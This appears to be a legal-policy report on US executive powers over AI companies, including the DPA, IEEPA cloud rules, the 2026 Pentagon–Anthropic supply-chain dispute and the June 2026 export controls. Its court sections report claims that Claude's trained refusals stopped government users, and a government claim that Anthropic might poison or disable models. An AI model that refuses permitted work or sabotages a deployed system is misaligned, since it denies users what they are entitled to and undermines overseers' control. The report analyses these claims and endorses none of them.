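Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. Three of its titles are still in force. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, a power that mattered in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Title III lets the president offer companies money to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several unrelated powers, including section 705, on collecting information, and section 708, which protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate under an approved agreement.

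The act's powers serve the "national defense", which the statute defines to include military and energy production, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. A president could justify many AI policies under that definition, for example by arguing that a model might help someone attack the power grid. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the act's purposes extend even to renewable energy. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used this breadth to subsidize industries they favor.

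Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, grants and promises to buy a company's output. For most grants and purchases, the president must personally determine that the product is essential to national defense and that Title III is the best way to deal with a shortage. President Biden made such a determination in March 2023 for printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging, both necessary for AI hardware. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could attach tracking or licensing terms to Title III contracts with makers of AI hardware.

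Most of the recent Title III announcements have been about energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. The Energy Department has offered up to $425 million for 13 coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. It has also offered up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to its *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Another presidential determination covers transformers and transmission lines, which data centers also need, so Title III funding could support AI without going to any AI company.

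The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal year 2027, mainly for chemicals, minerals and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). By comparison, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion in total since fiscal 2020.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the fall of 2025.

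| Period | Status of the expiring parts |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force under a six-year renewal |
| October 1 to mid-November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| Mid-November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the law that ended the shutdown |
| Until September 30, 2026 | In force under the annual defense act of December 2025 |
| Until December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

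The stopgap law prevented another lapse in the fall of 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. The president signed the law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The government could therefore still use the whole surviving act in early December 2026, but only for a few more days unless Congress extended it again.

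Four sections never expire. They are codified at 50 U.S.C. 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565:

- Section 4514 bars the government from using the act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. It also restricts orders to help with chemical or biological weapons.
- Section 4557 protects companies from liability for obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.
- Section 4558 is the section 708 power to approve voluntary agreements between companies.
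- Section 4565 is the legal basis for CFIUS reviews.

If the rest of the act lapsed, the government could still block a foreign investor from buying an AI company, and AI companies could still make approved safety agreements. But the government could not issue new priority orders under Title I or grant new subsidies under Title III.

It is less clear whether the president can still use section 705 during a lapse. The expiry clause covers the section, but section 705 lets the president demand information while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. A company that received a demand during a lapse could argue that the power had ended, and the government could respond that the power continued for two years after the act expired.

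### The DPA Modernization Act

A House committee approved the DPA Modernization Act by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would make these changes:

| | Current law | DPA Modernization Act |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Title I priority orders | Whenever the president considers them necessary for national defense, within some limits | Only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency |
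| Who approves Title III grants and purchases | The president personally | A member of the interagency DPA committee |
| Title III grants and purchases above a set amount | Over $50 million, an act of Congress | Over $100 million, notice to Congress |
| Unspent money the DPA fund may keep each year | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

In July the House added a renewal through 2031 to its annual defense bill, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The Modernization Act had no Senate companion bill as of August.

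Under the new Title I rule, a president who wanted to redirect an AI company's chips would first have to identify an emergency that the order addressed. This is a modest obstacle because a president can declare a national emergency alone, and dozens are already in force. But the company would have something specific to dispute in court. The Title III changes would make large subsidies easier, since an official could approve a $300 million chip-packaging project without the president personally deciding on it or Congress voting.

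### From industry surveys to AI reports

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the act. The government can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. A person who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials normally may not publish what it tells them.

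Before 2023, BIS mostly used the section for surveys of whether American industry could supply the military. It completed one on the supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022. Its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 went much further. It told Commerce to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term meant broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Companies had to report on three subjects:

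- how they trained the models, and how they protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them from theft
- how the models performed in red-teaming, tests in which people try to make a model do something harmful

Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No known general-purpose model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order. DeepSeek's V3 was later trained with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations.

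The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including their location. This applied to clusters whose chips were in one data center, had fast network links and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations per second, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month. The government could therefore learn about a cluster before its owner used it to train a reportable model.

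Commerce began demanding the information by late January 2024, the Institute for Law & AI found, but did not publish the terms of its demands at first. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would turn these demands into a regular system:

1. Each quarter, a company would tell BIS if it had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10²⁶ operations or the acquisition of a large enough cluster.
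2. BIS would send questions about training, security, weights and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. If it had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It justified the rule by arguing that the military would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and safe from theft or sabotage.

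### Was the reporting order legal?

Republican officials, libertarian writers and some technology lobbyists doubted that the DPA authorized the reporting requirement, arguing that the Act exists to increase production, not restrict it. But the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and section 705 is a power to gather information. A stronger objection is that the information must help the government administer the DPA. If officials mainly wanted the reports to regulate AI safety, a company could argue that they were using the section for a purpose Congress had not approved. BIS's emphasis on military needs was an answer to that argument.

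Critics also objected that AI was not a national emergency. This objection is weaker, because section 705 does not require an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both objections legally dubious.

It is harder to say whether section 705 allows an open-ended reporting duty. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time, while the AI reports had no end date. The section mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping without setting a time limit, which supports the government's position. But a court might ask whether Congress intended such an unusual use of an old power. The Institute also quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that peacetime use of section 705 to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. But his objection applied equally to the ordinary surveys, which BIS went on to run for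 three decades.

After the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling, a challenger would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine against continuing federal oversight of frontier AI. The government could answer that quarterly reporting by about 15 companies is a small burden. That answer would fail if BIS began using the reports to decide who may train a model.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it. BIS had not finalized the reporting rule, and no court had decided whether the demands were legal.

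The revocation did not change section 705 or Executive Order 13603, which delegates the power to Commerce, so BIS could still survey a few AI developers under its existing rules while the DPA is in force. Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing in November 2026, and BIS normally relies on section 705 for such surveys. A one-time survey of AI companies would be easy to defend. Quarterly reports would carry the same legal risk as in 2024, and BIS would do better to issue a regulation than rely on private letters. Either way, officials could use section 705 to learn that a dangerous model exists, but not to stop its release.

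### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

IEEPA lets the president investigate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In practice, the president issues an executive order and the Treasury or Commerce Department writes the detailed rules. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution.

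The foreign link matters most for AI. There is one when a Chinese company rents chips from an American cloud provider, but generally not when an American company trains a model at home with its own staff and money, however dangerous the model is. A president might argue that Gulf investors' shares give foreigners an interest in the company's property, but a court would probably be skeptical, because a small shareholder does not own the company's model weights.

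IEEPA also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news. When President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because TikTok's videos were likely to count as informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

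It is unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit it to material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Finished weights would meet that condition, but a chatbot's answer to a new question arguably would not. The exemption also excludes material subject to certain export controls, so the government has a better case if BIS already controls the weights.

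| Possible order under IEEPA | Likely legal strength |
|---|---|
| Ban American cloud companies from serving a named Chinese AI developer | Strong, because the customer is foreign and the service is not a publication |
| Ban the sale of secret model weights to a foreign buyer | Moderate, because the buyer is foreign but the exemption might apply |
| Ban an American company from posting weights online | Weak, because of the exemption and free speech |
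| Stop an American company's own training run | Very weak without a foreign interest |
| Charge American cloud companies a fee for each foreign customer | Very weak after the 2026 tariff ruling |

The tariff ruling, *Learning Resources*, left in place the powers to block or prohibit, which IEEPA names separately. The government may therefore be able to ban a Chinese company from renting American chips, even though IEEPA gives it no authority to charge the company for permission. The ruling also makes it risky to rely on a power the statute does not mention, such as ordering cloud companies to test their customers' models for safety.

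### Who is training on American clouds?

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The order relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Hackers could rent American servers under false names, attack American targets from them and disappear before investigators could trace them.

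Biden's 2023 order extended the use of emergency powers over cloud companies to cover AI training. A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required these companies to check customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same.

A cloud company would also have had to report to Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Its first report would have been due within 15 days. Commerce could then restrict particular foreign customers, or customers from a country with many malicious users.

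IEEPA is a fairly solid basis for such a rule because it expressly lets the president require records and reports about the transactions it covers. The weak point is that a company must check every customer, including Americans, to learn which ones are foreign. The government would have to argue that these checks are a necessary part of regulating the foreign accounts. A court might accept that argument for collecting names and addresses but reject it for continuous monitoring of what Americans do on rented chips.

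The rule would also have been hard to apply. Cloud companies often avoid looking at customers' data and may not know whether thousands of busy chips are training a model or running one. A Chinese developer could have evaded the rule by using a shell company in Singapore or renting from a cloud provider outside American control. But the rule would have covered data centers inside the United States, which the November 2026 export rule on rented chips covers less clearly.

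Commerce had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to require reports on AI training but kept his own 2021 order on identifying customers. The administration could therefore start a new rule with customer identification, though the president would do well to order the AI reports again first.

### Chinese models as foreign technology

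Another IEEPA program covers foreign technology that Americans use at home. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries". Commerce's implementing rules, 15 CFR part 791, apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. They let Commerce prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it if the technology comes from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

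Commerce first used these rules to ban a product in June 2024, when it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop updating its software for existing American customers that September. In January 2025 Commerce issued a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, starting with software in 2027 models. Commerce can therefore use the rules against one company or a whole class of products.

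The rules expressly mention technology integral to AI. Commerce could use them against a Chinese chatbot whose servers are in China, on the ground that Chinese authorities could demand Americans' conversations. This reasoning resembles officials' fear that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's access to customers' computers, and the government's argument about TikTok users' data, which the Supreme Court accepted in January 2025 when it upheld the 2024 law.

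Open-weight models are harder for Commerce to restrict under this program. When an American company downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it on its own servers, the company's data does not go to China, and DeepSeek cannot switch the model off or send it an update. The model might still pose a security risk by writing unsafe code or containing a hidden flaw, but Commerce would need evidence specific to that model. The company could also argue that published weights are informational materials, which this program cannot restrict because the program also depends on IEEPA.

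A ban would work best against large businesses. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their cloud services soon after its release, and would have complied with a ban. Commerce would struggle to find every person with a copy on a private computer. It would also have to decide whether the ban covered models that American companies built by modifying Chinese weights.

### Closing communications facilities

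Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations, or have the government take them over and compensate their owners, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. It also covers some other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Since almost all electronics emit some, the section can sound like a power to shut down AI, and commentators have wondered whether a president could use it to shut down parts of the internet.

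The Institute for Law & AI lists the section among the less promising powers for AI oversight, and the section's wording supports that judgment. The closure power covers radio stations and devices that could serve as navigational aids over more than five miles, and a rack of AI chips is neither. Congress added the language on navigational aids during the Cold War to keep enemy bombers from finding their targets.

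Data centers mostly connect to users through fiber-optic cables, which fall under the next subsection, 606(d), on wire communication. That subsection allows similar closures but requires a state or threat of war involving the United States, so a dangerous model release in peacetime would not be enough. Neither subsection has been tested against a modern data center. Even if a president used one to cut a data center's outside connections, the company would still have its models' weights and could keep training the models inside the building.

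## February to November 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can learn what an AI company has built through compulsory reporting, but that doesn't let them use the model as they like. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the DPA, then excluded it from defense work as a "supply-chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers government systems.

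### The contract and the two forbidden uses

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed.

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits because it could not see the military's requests to Claude.

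In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon AI contracts.

Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can already buy some Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

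The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

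AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander could hardly wait for a company's permission during an attack, but the Pentagon could have avoided that problem by buying a different model.

### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military needs it.

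Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said the two sides were "very close".

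### How Title I orders work

The Pentagon does not appear to have carried out its threat to use the DPA. Hegseth probably meant Title I, which covers priority orders. In 2021, Fischer and colleagues saw little need to use the act's production powers for software.

A priority order works as follows:

1. An agency or its contractor places an order with a rating and a delivery date. A "DO" order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a "DX" order goes ahead of both.
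2. The company must normally accept the order. It has 15 working days to respond to a DO order and 10 to respond to a DX order.
3. The company delays other work if necessary, and puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs.
4. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible faces up to a year in prison.

A company must reject a rated order if it cannot deliver by the required date, and must then offer the earliest date it can meet. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may also refuse if the buyer won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" or if the company does not supply the item.

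Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. Today it might try to reserve a fifth of an AI company's computing capacity for military work. Officials have barely used the allocation power since that war, although they did use Title I to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have therefore said little about the allocation power's limits.

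### Applying Title I to Claude

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Title I's reach depends on what the government demands.

If the Pentagon wanted Claude on the existing terms, but with its requests answered first when computing was scarce, it could place an ordinary priority order. Agencies regularly place such orders for software and computing services, so Anthropic would have little basis to refuse. The order would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and was objecting to the terms.

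If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the two limits, the government could argue that only the contract would change, since Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same. It could also rely on the allocation power, which expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it offers no customer Claude without them. It could also cite its right to insist on its regular terms of sale, though Commerce could override that right.

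Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government here. Facts that later came out in court also help the government. Anthropic had already changed its terms for the military, and the two limits had no effect on how the model worked.

The government's case would be much weaker if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse to supply something it does not make. Some agencies have read the act as allowing them to order new products anyway. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, replies that if Congress wanted that, it should have said so clearly. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

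The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies to produce things.

Both of the more aggressive demands could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. The doctrine is a weak objection to a simple priority order, because Congress clearly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry. It becomes a stronger objection if the government claims that a law written for factories lets it choose what an AI model will refuse to do.

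Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem. If a company's choices about how to train a model are editorial decisions, the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection goes. Removing a contract term would raise less of a speech problem because Anthropic would not have to change what Claude says.

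Because refusing such an order could be a crime, a company that received one would probably comply under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. Rozenshtein noted that the threat alone might therefore change a company's behavior. The threat did not work on Anthropic, but other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Two supply-chain laws

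Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that use similar names for the risk but define it differently. Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010, after concern grew that foreign-made technology could expose military systems to attack. The 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
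|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
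| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the alternatives | To the supplier, with a chance to respond, though an urgent threat can justify a delay |
| Effect on other contractors | They may have to keep the supplier out of work on covered systems | They may have to keep the supplier out of work for the agency |
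| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Neither law lets the Pentagon ban contractors from all business with a supplier. A defense company might have to remove Claude from the software it writes for a missile program, but it could still use Claude to design advertisements for its civilian aircraft. Some companies may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep the two kinds of work apart. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by attorneys at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider dropping it.

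Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It said the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's February 27 order and the section 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled against all three permanently. She made clear that the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

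Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael had complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years while giving Anthropic a top-secret security clearance. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe that, partly because nobody had called the company untrustworthy before the dispute became public.

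She also held that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government produced no contrary evidence. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" future versions before delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to use it. Many other software suppliers could hide something in an update, so this risk was not specific to Anthropic.

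The Pentagon had made procedural mistakes too. The law required Hegseth to discuss alternatives when he told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he discussed none. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested barring contractors from dealing with AI developers that ignore federal safety terms. That proposal could face similar objections, but it relies on a different purchasing law, so Lin's ruling does not settle whether it would be legal.

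Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some of its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his ban.

### The appeals court ruling

The case in Washington concerned the designation under section 4713. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

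At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from a company it did not trust (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). That would not have fully solved the Pentagon's problem, because its contractors could still have used Claude in their military work. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, but the appeals court did not require Hegseth to try them first.

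On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without bad intentions. The majority looked at what Anthropic had done, which was to train Claude to refuse some tasks. Those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote "kill switch". But he wrote that the military could not be expected to use models "trapped in amber". The Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic influences the model's behavior each time it trains one.

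The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Every major AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition could cover all of these developers, and their main remaining protection would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary.

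Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on March 19 and Hegseth rejected the company's response on June 3. But Hegseth had already announced in February that his decision was final, so Anthropic had little chance of changing his mind. Lin had cited a 2026 decision in which the same appeals court was stricter about the label "Chinese military company" and refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker.

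The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Some evidence supports this. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting the term. But Amodei had already criticized military uses of AI in a January essay and a February interview. Lin was also judging the president's ban and the order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over one contract.

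Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should have a meaning similar to that of nearby words such as "sabotage" and should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

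### What remained in force in November

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

| Government action | Result |
|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
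| Designation under section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | The appeals court upheld it |

Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon work, but civilian agencies could buy Claude. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

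The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That forecast is based on only three cases, and appeals courts rarely agree to such rehearings.

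### What the government can get by contract

The government can get much of what it wants from an AI company without compelling it, by making its terms a condition of the sale and buying elsewhere if the company refuses.

| Buyer's worry | Possible contract term | What the term leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The company forbids a lawful use | A right to any lawful use | The model may still refuse because of its training |
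| The company switches the model off | A copy on machines the government controls | The government still depends on the company for new versions |
| A new version behaves differently | A right to test it and keep the old one for a set time | The old version falls behind |
| The company trains on government data | A ban on doing so | The government may struggle to check if the company hosts the model |
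| The company stops selling to the government | Advance notice and help with the transition | There may be no equally good replacement |

The Pentagon already had several of these protections with Claude, including its own testing and control over new versions, but it did not have the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's January order gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts.

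The clause is less clear than it sounds because the law and the Pentagon's policies can change. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy without Congress, so a company that wants a firm limit needs to write it into the contract.

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a compromise with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but referred to existing legal limits and let OpenAI keep its own technical safeguards. OpenAI later added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the deal offered stronger protections than Anthropic's earlier contract, but Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the full contract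 is not public and the safeguards would operate on classified systems.

White House guidance from April 2025 directs civilian agencies to stop AI companies from training on nonpublic government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier. A December 2025 memo set a March 2026 deadline for them to update their purchasing policies so that contracts require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo follows President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI".

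In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also have prevented those systems from refusing requests because of the company's policies. A company that accepted such a clause might have to retrain its model, and the government would find it hard to compel retraining under the DPA.

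Most frontier developers can afford to refuse these terms. But a supply-chain-risk designation would cost them much more than lost federal sales, because it can also affect their sales to contractors and frighten other customers. Under the appeals court's reading of section 4713, the head of a civilian agency could also threaten a designation, but would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security.

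## June 2026: export controls applied to AI models

The Pentagon's designation barred Anthropic from military work but still let it sell Claude to almost everyone else. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went further and required a license before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide the same evening.

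### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). On June 9, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure could use it.

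At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license to export either model to any destination or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

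In export law, a foreign person is generally someone who has neither American citizenship nor a green card, or a company incorporated abroad. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have identified a Canadian engineer in Chicago or a German using an American employer's account. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and each mistake might have been an illegal export, so it switched the models off for every customer, including Americans, even though the order was about foreigners. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

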